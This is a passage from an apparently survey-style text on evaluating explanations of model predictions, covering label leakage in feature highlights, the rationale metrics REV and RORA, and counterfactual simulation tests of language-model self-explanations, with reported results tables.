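The value is highest, at zero, when the subset gives the same probabilities as the full input. In the hospital example, adding "denies" to the rest of the note lowers the probability of readmission by 25 points, so a method that explains "readmission" ranks the word near the bottom. Under SHAP-KL, the note without "denies" has a value of about −0.16 and the full note has a value of 0. The word therefore earns credit for correcting the picture. (The actual method averages this credit over many subsets.)

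The experiments covered heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many class-dependent methods given the true label scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full input. An imperfect evaluator could cause some of this. But distribution-aware methods, which cannot leak on average, exceeded the full input's score by much less, so most of the excess was probably leakage.

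The advantage was less consistent with predicted labels. Jethani and colleagues scored each method by the log-probability an evaluator gave the true label as it saw more of the top-ranked features. Values closer to zero are better. SHAP-KL clearly beat SHAP on heart recordings (−0.073 against −0.097) and tied with it on retinal images (−1.596 against −1.598). On discharge notes, the only text in the study, it did very slightly worse (−0.618 against −0.615). Jethani and colleagues accept that neither type of method is clearly preferable in this setting. They also defend class-dependent methods when a user wants the same class explained for every input, for instance to see which parts of a molecule make it kill bacteria. The choice of class can't leak the label in such cases because it is the same for every input.

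### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, try to define what these cases have in common. They imagine a method that explains diagnoses by highlighting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when a common cold is more likely. Both facts are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a reader can infer it from which one is highlighted.

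A highlight provides two kinds of information: the values of the highlighted features, and the fact that the method selected those features. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and Eᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly v. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ p(y | xᵥ = a).

In words, an explanation encodes the label if knowing that the method chose these features changes the label's probability, even after we account for the features' values. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia, regardless of height, but 95% of those whose height the method highlights have it. The explanation then encodes the label. When an explanation does not encode, everything it reveals about the label is in the highlighted values, which Puli and colleagues describe as "what you see is what you get". They note that the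 definition can also be used with the task model's output as y, as it would be in a simulation test.

The definition also covers less obvious cases. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method might identify "not great" as the verdict on the movie and yet highlight "terrible", because that word signals a bad review more strongly. The highlight looks sensible even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

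In another kind of case, a method highlights the deciding evidence and leaves out whatever made it the deciding evidence. Puli and colleagues tested this with composite images in which a color patch determines whether the label, cat or dog, comes from the upper or the lower animal picture. They compared EVAL-X with their own score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the label in the choice of features).

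The second term is zero if and only if the explanation does not encode the label. The paper sets the weight α to 20. Random guessing between the two labels would score about −0.69.

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color patch and the animal picture it points to | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal picture | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal picture that the color points to | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
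| A strong but possibly irrelevant feature, as with "terrible" | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A position code | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But among explanations that fall short of that score, EVAL-X can rank one that encodes above one that does not, as it does here. This matters in practice because people want short highlights, which often cannot reach the best score. STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. A non-encoding explanation can still be poor, since always showing the lower picture is uninformative half the time.

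Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to a language model, Llama 3. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They instructed Llama 3 to judge the sentiment about the movie and select all the words it had relied on. Its highlights scored −2.78, far below −0.69. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. A reader who saw only "resplendent" would conclude that the model had reacted to a positive word.

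The harm from this depends on what the reader can see. In the test of Pruthi and colleagues, the simulator receives the full review with each highlight during training. It could learn the rule that the highlight leaves out, because the highlight moves to the other adjective whenever the review ends in "reverse the adjectives". The same highlights would mislead someone who sees only the selected word.

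The definition does not cover free-text rationales. It compares the selected features with the same features in inputs where the method selected something else, and a sentence written by a model is not a selection from the input. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that highlights cannot explain every answer. One of their examples is a question about who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021, where a useful explanation has to state that the year was 2024. They warn that such written explanations can also encode the answer, and leave detecting this to future work.

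## REV: scoring a rationale against a restatement of the answer

*REV*, by Chen, Brahman and colleagues, compares a free-text rationale with a sentence that already states the answer, and scores only what the rationale adds. A rationale may reveal the answer, but it gets no credit for doing so.

One example in the REV paper is the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", with the answer "refrigerator". Combining the two gives the statement "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." As a rationale, this is vacuous because it repeats the question and answer without giving a reason. A simulator can still use it to pick the answer, so simulation accuracy cannot distinguish it from a rationale that explains how cold preserves food.

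### Information that a given model can use

REV stands for Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that, under this assumption, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. Their alternative, V-information, counts only the information that a chosen family of models, V, can use. It measures how much a text reduces the family's uncertainty about a label. Uncertainty here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the family's best model assigns to the right label.

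Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended this to the information that something adds beyond a baseline. They give the baseline to both of the models they compare, so the new material gets credit for what it adds and loses nothing for leaving out what the baseline already contains. In REV, the baseline is the vacuous rationale B. For a rationale R and a label Y, the conditional V-information is

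I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B),

where H is the uncertainty that remains after the best model in the family has read the text to the right of the bar. The score for a single item, with label y, rationale r and vacuous rationale b, is

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

Suppose an evaluator gives the label a probability of 0.5 after reading the vacuous sentence, and 0.8 once it also has the rationale. With natural logarithms, the score is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. A rationale that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and one that supports a different answer and lowers the probability to 0.2 scores about −0.92. The score has no lower limit, but in this case it cannot exceed ln(1/0.5), about 0.69, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

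The theory allows negative scores for single items. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) explain in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that the information can be negative for one item even though its average cannot. In practice, even an average REV score can fall below zero, because trained evaluators only approximate the best models in the family.

### Two evaluators that never see the question

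Chen and colleagues fine-tune two T5 Large models as evaluators. One takes only the vacuous rationale as input, and the other takes both the rationale and the vacuous rationale. They train both models on human rationales to output the gold label, then apply them to any pair of a rationale and a label, even when the label is a task model's wrong answer.

Another T5 model writes the vacuous sentences for questions. For sentence pairs, a template states that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis. A paraphrasing model then rewords the result so the evaluators cannot just learn the template.

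Neither evaluator receives the original question or the list of options. The mushroom sentence contains the answer, "refrigerator", but some uncertainty about the answer can remain because, judging from the sentence alone, the question might have been about what to keep in a refrigerator.

This comparison also lets empty rationales score well. In tests on ECQA, a collection of detailed human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions, Jiang and colleagues found that a rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436, while the human rationales averaged 0.284. Repeating the question helps the evaluator identify which part of the vacuous sentence is the answer, but it adds nothing for people judging the explanation, who already know the question.

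### Comparison with LAS and Rationale Quality

Chen and colleagues compared REV on ECQA with LAS and with Rationale Quality (RQ), which Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith had defined in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. For a gold label y*, RQ is the difference between two accuracies:

RQ = Acc(y* from x and r) − Acc(y* from x).

RQ does not control for leakage, so a rationale that only names the gold label gets the largest possible gain. *Measuring Association* acknowledges that a low RQ can mean either poor rationales or poor answers from the task model. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* reports this kind of score for generated ECQA rationales, which lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 44.6%.

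Chan and colleagues tested the bare predicted label with simulators trained in the same way as RQ's. The label raised accuracy by 17.9 points on the first version of CoS-E and 21.2 on the second. Human rationales had RQ scores of 21.3 and 19.1 on the same versions. The target labels differ between the two studies, but the bare label evidently raises accuracy about as much as a human explanation does.

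On ECQA, all three measures ranked human rationales first. LAS and RQ also gave high scores to vacuous rationales, while REV gave them low scores. Those low scores follow almost directly from REV's definition, because a second copy of the vacuous sentence adds nothing to the first.

Restatements are a harder test for REV when their wording differs from the baseline's. Some published examples, though only single cases, show that REV can reward them. One CoS-E question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. The generated rationale repeated the question and ended "you might do plenty of fun". It scored 1.47, about six times the average for human CoS-E rationales.

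Chen and colleagues also used REV to score sentences that mention the answer without explaining it, taken from a database of general facts for 250 ECQA answers. For a question about how dogs communicate, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37, while the human rationale scored 2.11. But "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, nearly as much as the human explanation of why you would put a car in a driveway (0.48). On average, the irrelevant sentences scored 0.26 and the human rationales 1.14, so REV clearly separates the two groups but still gives irrelevant sentences a positive score.

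### Agreement with human judgments

For the human evaluation, Chen and colleagues took 230 ECQA test questions with four rationales each, one written by people and three by T5 task models. The first model explained the gold answer, the second gave an answer and then a rationale, and the third wrote a rationale before choosing an answer. For each rationale, three crowdworkers judged whether it justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from none (0) to enough (3). Rationales that did not justify the answer scored −1.

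The workers ranked the human rationales first, followed by those written for gold answers, those written after the model's own answer, and those written before it. REV produced the same order with each of four evaluator architectures. LAS and RQ reversed the last two.

This is evidence that REV measures what its designers intended, because the workers judged nearly the same thing that the score is meant to measure. It does not test how REV handles vacuous rationales, which the researchers left out because they had trained the workers to recognize them.

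A second comparison used 250 rationales that GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote for gold answers. In 80% of cases, the sign of REV matched people's judgments of whether the rationale supported the answer. LAS was zero for 56% of these rationales, and RQ was zero for 60%. A zero is hard to interpret because the simulator may have predicted the answer from the question alone.

### Supporting an answer and predicting it

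Unlike a simulator, REV's evaluators receive the label inside the vacuous sentence, and the score measures how much support the rationale adds for that label. The evaluators are also trained on human rationales and gold labels, so their training doesn't reflect how a particular task model behaves. If a model picks an answer for a bad reason and then writes a good justification, REV will give the justification a high score.

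REV aims to give no credit to a rationale that only restates the predicted label, whereas Chan and colleagues required a measure to rank such a rationale highest. A high score on either kind of measure does not show that a person could use the rationale to predict what the model will do next.

One ECQA item shows how the three scores differ. Asked where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer, a task model answered "desk", but its rationale concluded that there would be more than one "in office". The item scores were:

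| Measure | Score | What the rationale did |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | −1 | Led the simulator away from the task model's output |
| RQ | 1 | Led the predictor to the gold label |
| REV | −4.75 | Cut the probability of "desk" by a factor of more than 100 |

REV can detect that a rationale supports a different answer, but it does not measure whether the answer or the rationale is true. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added noise to a task model's input. Asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, the model answered "backache" instead of "get tired". Its rationale described backache as being unable to move "backwards or forwards in a straight line". This rationale scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for the rationale the model gave without noise, when it answered correctly.

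Larger models also wrote reasoning that supported their answers whether or not the answers were correct. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA write their reasoning before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. Chen and colleagues accept that REV ignores factual accuracy and recommend using it alongside accuracy.

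He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested whether new information in an explanation could help people decide when to trust a model's answers about images they cannot see. They used a simplified version of REV's idea, in which GPT-4o splits an explanation into pieces and discards those that repeat the question and answer. The explanation scores 1 if anything is left and 0 otherwise. Across three models and three datasets, explanations of correct answers scored on average only 0.004 higher than explanations of wrong ones. This version is much cruder than REV, and the example in its prompt counts the remark that the other options seem irrelevant as new information. Still, an explanation can easily add details to a wrong answer. One explanation scored 1 by citing the lighting and shadows in a photograph to support the answer "noon", when the correct answer was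 "afternoon".

### When the restatement already settles the answer

REV's baseline has to include the answer, because otherwise a rationale could earn credit for saying only "the answer is B". But Jiang and colleagues object that the vacuous sentence used as the baseline may determine the label by itself. If an evaluator gives the right label a probability of 0.99 after reading that sentence, no rationale can score more than about 0.01, however good it is.

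The danger is greatest when every item has the same few labels. In e-SNLI, one vacuous rationale reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." An evaluator does not need to know anything about dogs or beaches, because the word "indicates" points to entailment. When the answers vary by question, the evaluator still has to find the answer in the sentence. The average REV scores fit this difference:

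| Dataset | Possible answers | Human rationales | Written for the gold answer | Written after the model's answer | Written before the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Five options, different for each question | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | Five options, different for each question | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another) | Two options | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
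| e-SNLI | Three fixed labels | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI scores to the rationales, most of which follow the dataset's stock sentence patterns and give no reasoning. The scores may also be low because the vacuous sentences leave little uncertainty to remove, as the objection holds, and both explanations may be partly right. An average score cannot exceed the uncertainty that the vacuous sentences leave, so the human rationales' score of 0.075 shows that at least that much was available on e-SNLI. The rationales that T5 wrote for the same gold labels gained only 0.008, so a lack of room cannot explain their whole shortfall. But these scores don't show whether a much better rationale could have gained more than 0.075.

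On QuaRTz, the human rationales removed twice as much uncertainty as there is in a blind choice between two known options (ln 2, or about 0.69). The evaluator's uncertainty was evidently about what the possible answers were, as well as which one was right. Part of a high REV score may therefore come from helping the evaluator locate the answer.

Jiang and colleagues found the clearest case of the problem on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Human rationales, which list the relevant facts, averaged −0.038, while bare statements such as "The answer is True" averaged 0.147. If those statements made the evaluator practically certain of the right label, they would have earned the highest score possible, because 0.147 was all the uncertainty that the vacuous sentences had left. That much uncertainty corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%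 for the right label.

On ECQA, where the options vary, the same kind of statement scored −0.010 and vacuous rationales scored 0.013, both far below the 0.284 for human rationales. Jiang and colleagues' own method, RORA, uses no vacuous baseline. It measures what a rationale adds to the question and trains the evaluator to ignore words that leak the label.

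## RORA: teaching the evaluator to ignore words that leak the label

In RORA, short for "robust free-text rationale evaluation", Jiang and colleagues treat a rationale as a mixture of leaks and other content, and they want to credit only the other content. For a question X, a label Y and a rationale R, they aim to measure

I(R without its leaks → Y | X).

The notation is the same as for REV, with the question as the baseline. Leaks and reasons usually can't be separated cleanly, so RORA only approximates this quantity.

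One of the test items is the question "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?", with the answer True. It has four versions of the rationale:

| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Gold (written by people) | "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." |
| Gold plus leak | The gold rationale, followed by "The answer is True." |
| Vacuous | "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." |
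| Leak only | "The answer is True." |

### Finding the leaking words and rewriting them

A small model first learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. For true-or-false questions, Jiang and colleagues use fastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of the words in a text. An attribution method called integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributed to the predictions. The researchers average these estimates over the whole dataset to give each word a single score, then flag the words above a threshold. In "The answer is True", the small model can rely only on "True". Jiang and colleagues choose a weak model because they expect it to be too simple to learn any reasoning, so the words it relies on should mostly be shortcuts.

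A second model, T5, learns to restore the flagged words from the label, the question and the rationale with those words blanked out. It then fills the blanks once for each possible label, here True and False. The leak-only rationale should become "The answer is True" in one version and "The answer is False" in the other.

T5 mostly restores words that don't depend on the label. If the small model had wrongly flagged "horses" in the gold rationale, T5 would probably restore it under both labels, because the question is about riding a horse. Jiang and colleagues can therefore flag words aggressively.

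### Training on every version

The training data now exist in two versions, one with every rationale rewritten to support the answer True and one with every rationale rewritten to support False, while the gold labels stay the same. An evaluator that copies the word after "The answer is" will get every true item right and every false item wrong in the first version, and the reverse in the second. A fact that reads the same in both versions, such as "Horses are bigger than people", remains as useful as before.

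The evaluator trains on both versions with invariant risk minimization, a method that pushes a model to use only those features whose relation to the label is the same in every version of the data. If Lᵉ is the evaluator's prediction loss on version e, the total loss is

L = Σ [Lᵉ + λ · (slope of Lᵉ)²], summed over the versions.

The slope measures how quickly the loss on one version would change if all the evaluator's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If scaling would reduce that loss, the evaluator is not yet at its best on that version and incurs a penalty. An evaluator that relies on words that change between versions can't be at its best on all of them at once, so it can't avoid the penalty. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength.

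A separate model trains on the questions without rationales, to serve as the baseline. The final score is the average, over the test items, of

log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x),

where the first probability comes from the evaluator and the second from the baseline model. The test rationales are the original ones, with any leaks still in place. If the baseline gives the right label a probability of 0.55 and the evaluator gives it 0.62, the item scores about 0.12.

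### Why blanking out the words is not enough

Simply deleting the flagged words before scoring can still leave the label exposed, because the remaining words can reveal what was deleted. In "Napoleon ___ own a car", the form "own" instead of "owned" suggests that the missing words are "did not". In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could use such clues.

RORA also considers invariance training on the original and blanked-out versions of each rationale. This fails because an evaluator can use the leaked label when it is present and the reasons when it is blanked out. That strategy is optimal on both versions, so it incurs no penalty, and leaking rationales still score higher. Rewriting avoids the problem because it puts "The answer is False" next to items whose label is True.

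*READER* (2026) shows that removing the label's name can help very little. Its system judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale for its verdict. A classifier that read only the rationale recovered the verdict 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% of the time after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "human". Some of the remaining clues may be genuine reasons, which RORA would ideally keep.

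### Planted leaks on StrategyQA

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, whose gold rationales list facts without spelling out the reasoning steps. A good measure should score the gold rationales nearly the same with and without the planted sentence, and rank both above the vacuous and leak-only versions. Most of the scores below come from T5-base evaluators. RORA also has a version that uses DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, and a version without leak control, which skips the flagging, the rewriting and the invariance penalty. The measures use different scales, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

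| Measure | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without leak control | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the two full versions of RORA meet both requirements. LAS cannot be computed when the planted sentence makes every rationale leak, and its scores for vacuous sentences are more than five times as high as those for gold rationales. RQ scores are far higher for "The answer is True" than for the facts about people and horses.

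Vacuous rationales have an LAS of 0.131, or 13.1 points, well below their raw accuracy gain of 37.6 points, as measured by RQ. If nearly all of them leaked, the few that did not must have lowered the simulator's accuracy by roughly 12 points. LAS thus penalized the vacuous rationales somewhat, but only because a few happened to mislead the simulator.

The row without leak control also indicates the maximum possible score. If the planted sentence made the evaluator certain of the answer, its score of 0.673 equals all the uncertainty the question left, which is close to that of a coin toss (ln 2, or about 0.69). With leak control, the same sentence scored 0.038, about 6% of the maximum, so RORA removed most of the leak but not all of it.

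The gold rationales reached only 17% of that maximum. The low score is probably due more to the evaluator than to the rationales, since a person who read the three facts about Chuck Norris would have little doubt about the answer. T5-base has to combine the facts itself, and DeBERTa seems to do this better.

### Planted leaks on ECQA

Because ECQA's answer options differ between questions, Jiang and colleagues replaced fastText with a small LSTM network. It encodes the options separately and picks the best match. The researchers also scored the human explanations from CoS-E.

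| Measure | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leak only | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.398 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.128 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.198 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.235 |

LAS ranks the rationale that only leaks the label above the gold rationale, but RORA ranks the gold rationale higher by a wide margin. REV also ranks the two correctly, because a rationale alone does not determine the label when the answer options vary.

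The bare leak's LAS is 51 points, higher than its raw gain of 43. Since LAS weights the two leakage groups equally, the smaller group must have gained more than the larger one. If the smaller group was the non-leaking one, T5 failed to recover some answers from the planted sentence alone but succeeded once it also had the question. The leakage indicator would then have classified those leaks as non-leaking, which would have raised the score.

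Adding the planted sentence to gold rationales is a weak test on ECQA because many of those rationales may already state the answer. For example, one question asks which town is known for disco. The gold rationale describes the beaches of Rio de Janeiro, asserts that Rio is known for disco, and rejects the other four options. Another sentence naming Rio adds almost nothing, and even LAS and RQ barely change when the planted sentence is added to the gold rationales. This rationale also doesn't explain why Rio is known for disco. Rationales like this may get part of their high RORA score from ruling out the other options.

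RORA handles restatements less well than bare labels here. Vacuous rationales, such as "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco", averaged 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for human explanations from CoS-E. Many CoS-E explanations are poor, but 0.325 is still a high score for restatements.

### Agreement with human ratings

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for the StrategyQA answers. Three crowdworkers rated each rationale for all 229 test questions, on the scale from −1 to 3 that Chen and colleagues had used for REV. The average scores were:

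| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA without leak control | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA ranks the four models in the same order as people do. But RQ and RORA without leak control also produce this order, so the ranking is only weak evidence that leak control works. The four models differ so much in ability that a measure can rank them correctly while still rewarding leaks.

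Scoring single rationales is a harder test. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, and REV's had a correlation of 0.05 (Pearson's r). Rank correlation gave nearly identical results. RORA is clearly better than REV, but its scores account for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. Jiang and colleagues do not report this correlation for RQ or for RORA without leak control, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from ignoring leaks and how much from using the question as the baseline.

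### Choosing the threshold and the penalty

The experimenter must set the threshold for flagging words and the weight of the invariance penalty. Jiang and colleagues varied both settings on StrategyQA, using the DeBERTa version. When they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, which flags more words, the score for vacuous rationales fell sharply to about zero. Gold rationales with the planted sentence scored higher than those without it at first, then slightly lower. The ranking of the four language models stayed correct throughout.

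RORA tests seven penalty weights from 1 to 1,000. As the weight rose from 1 to 20, the scores for gold rationales with and without the leak converged, so the rewritten training data do not seem to be enough without a reasonably strong penalty. Above 100, the evaluator also began to ignore useful content, and scores fell towards zero. The main results use a weight of 10.

These ranges are fairly wide, which is reassuring. However, the researchers knew which scores ought to match because they had planted the leaks. Someone who applies RORA to a new dataset won't know this unless they also plant leaks, which would be a sensible precaution.

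### Words that leak and words that explain

RORA assumes that whatever a small model can exploit is a leak. This is doubtful because simple clues can also be good reasons. In the e-SNLI explanation "A girl is not a boy", "not" helps a small model guess "contradiction", but the explanation also depends on it. If the rewriter turned the sentence into "A girl is a boy" for the entailment label, the evaluator would learn to disregard a good explanation. The same could happen to "People can ride horses" if "can" appeared mostly in rationales for True.

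The rewriting step preserves words that have little to do with the label, such as "horses", but it can't preserve a word like "not", which is easy to predict from the label because it carries the reason. In the paper's example, a question about a dessert, the step changes some words in the gold rationale that are part of its reasoning.

How much this matters probably depends on the rationales. On StrategyQA, leak control lowered the score of the human rationales only from 0.121 to 0.115, so it seems to have removed little useful information. The score of GPT-4's rationales dropped from 0.501 to 0.283. At least one of them ends with "The answer: yes", which should lose credit. But some of the drop could also come from reasons that the small model misclassified as leaks, and the experiments do not separate the two.

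The small model can also miss leaks that depend on an unusual combination of words, because FastText largely ignores word order and a word's score is an average over the whole dataset. A larger evaluator might still learn to use these leaks.

Later studies of reasoning traces, the long text in which language models work through a problem before answering, often define leaks more narrowly. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a language model that marks a leak only where the trace gives the complete correct answer in one continuous statement. The model is told not to solve the task or piece together partial hints. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses fixed text patterns or a language model, depending on the dataset, to find stated answers. It then withdraws credit for any response where the part of the trace shown to the other model already contains the answer.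 These rules should rarely mistake a reason for a leak, but they miss every hint that doesn't fully state the answer.

Other recent measures don't address leakage. *Chart-RVR* (2025) scores rationales about charts by how much they raise the log-probability of the correct answer, given the image. RORA computes the same kind of difference, but Chart-RVR's formula has no correction for leaks. Without that correction, RORA gave "The answer is True" the highest score in the table on StrategyQA. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) had language models rate rationales on 12 attributes, including plausibility and completeness. None of the 12 concerns whether the rationale gives away its answer, although a bare label should do badly on informativeness.

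RORA also takes a lot of work to apply. Each new set of rationales needs its own small model, rewriter and evaluator, so comparing four explanation systems means training 12 models plus the baseline. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, chose not to use LAS, REV or RORA. They said that training for these measures depends heavily on a particular data structure, which did not suit their study of explanations for readers at different levels, and they also cited major reproducibility problems. They instead used a general-purpose measure in which a language model lists the errors in a text and deducts points for each. This measure avoids the training but does not specifically address leakage.

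### Support for a label and the model's own reasons

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not check whether a rationale is factual or consistent. It also does not show that a rationale reflects how a task model reached its output. The StrategyQA experiment had no such output to explain, because the language models received each question with its gold answer and only had to justify it.

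One of these questions is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, two American baseball teams. The gold answer is True. GPT-4 gave the length of the wall and the teams' home cities, and concluded "yes". GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't give a rationale because the answer was not accurate. This reply doesn't support True, so it deserves a low RORA score, but it is very informative for someone trying to predict how GPT-3.5 would answer the question on its own.

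## Predicting the model's answer to a changed input

RORA and REV are designed to separate the information an explanation adds from what it leaks about the answer. Much recent work on language models instead uses counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal did with people in 2020. The simulator sees the explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed input.

The older forward test is hard to use with language models because they often explain their answers with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. A chain of thought usually ends with the answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the prompts required every explanation to end with "So the answer is", followed by yes or no. This applied to both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after answering. If the test used the same input,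 the last line alone would reveal every output.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind REV) gives leakage as one reason for testing explanations on other inputs. In its main example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes to the same question about pork belly, but it answered no.

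In their method, a language model reads the explanation and writes related questions. Annotators then judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question, given the original question and answer. They set aside questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of remaining questions where the implied answer matches the explained model's actual answer. It was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers.

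As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure therefore detects explanations that conflict with the model's behavior. However, a trivial explanation such as "The answer is yes" could still have high precision, because it implies an answer only to questions that are almost the same as the original, and the model would probably answer those the same way. A separate score for the variety of the questions would be low. Precision also has no baseline, so it does not show how well the annotators could have predicted the model's new answers from the original answer alone.

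### Showing the original answer in both conditions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a simulator predicts the model's answer to the changed question twice, once with the explanation and once without it. The prediction without the explanation is the baseline. Both times, the simulator sees the original question, the model's original answer and the changed question. As in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, an explanation that only restates the original answer therefore gives the simulator no new information.

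If A₀ is simulation accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations achieve. A rise from 80% to 86% closes 30% of the gap to a perfect score, while a rise from 50% to 56% closes 12%. But small random differences in accuracy become large differences in NSG when the baseline is close to 100%.

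The changed inputs mostly come from real records. Six datasets describe people such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about each person. Mayne and colleagues sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then paired records that differ in at most two features. They wanted to avoid the impossible cases that artificial edits can produce. An earlier editing method, when they applied it to the cancer data, produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars, which they generated with a program. The full test has 7,000 pairs.

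They tested 18 task models, from very small open ones to the leading models of early 2026, and averaged the results over five simulators. Explanations raised accuracy for every task model. The table shows the lowest gain, the highest gain and three of the larger models:

| Task model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
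| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the simulators' predictions considerably worse (−30.4%). Even a perfect explanation could not score 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Qwen 3 32B scored 35.6%, compared with an estimated maximum of 77.8%.

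The gain depends heavily on the baseline. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen 3 models with a baseline in which the simulator saw only the changed question. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main test, now had the highest gain in its family. This model gives the same answer to almost every record in a dataset, so a simulator learns a lot from seeing a single answer. Against this baseline, an explanation that said only "the answer is yes" would earn credit for revealing that answer. The comparison was a robustness check, and every gain was still positive, but part of each gain came from the original answer rather than the explanation.

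### Explanations borrowed from other models

Even when both conditions include the original answer, an explanation might help for reasons that have little to do with the task model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. In the main comparison, the models' own explanations did slightly better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models (35.9% against 31.7%) and smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%).

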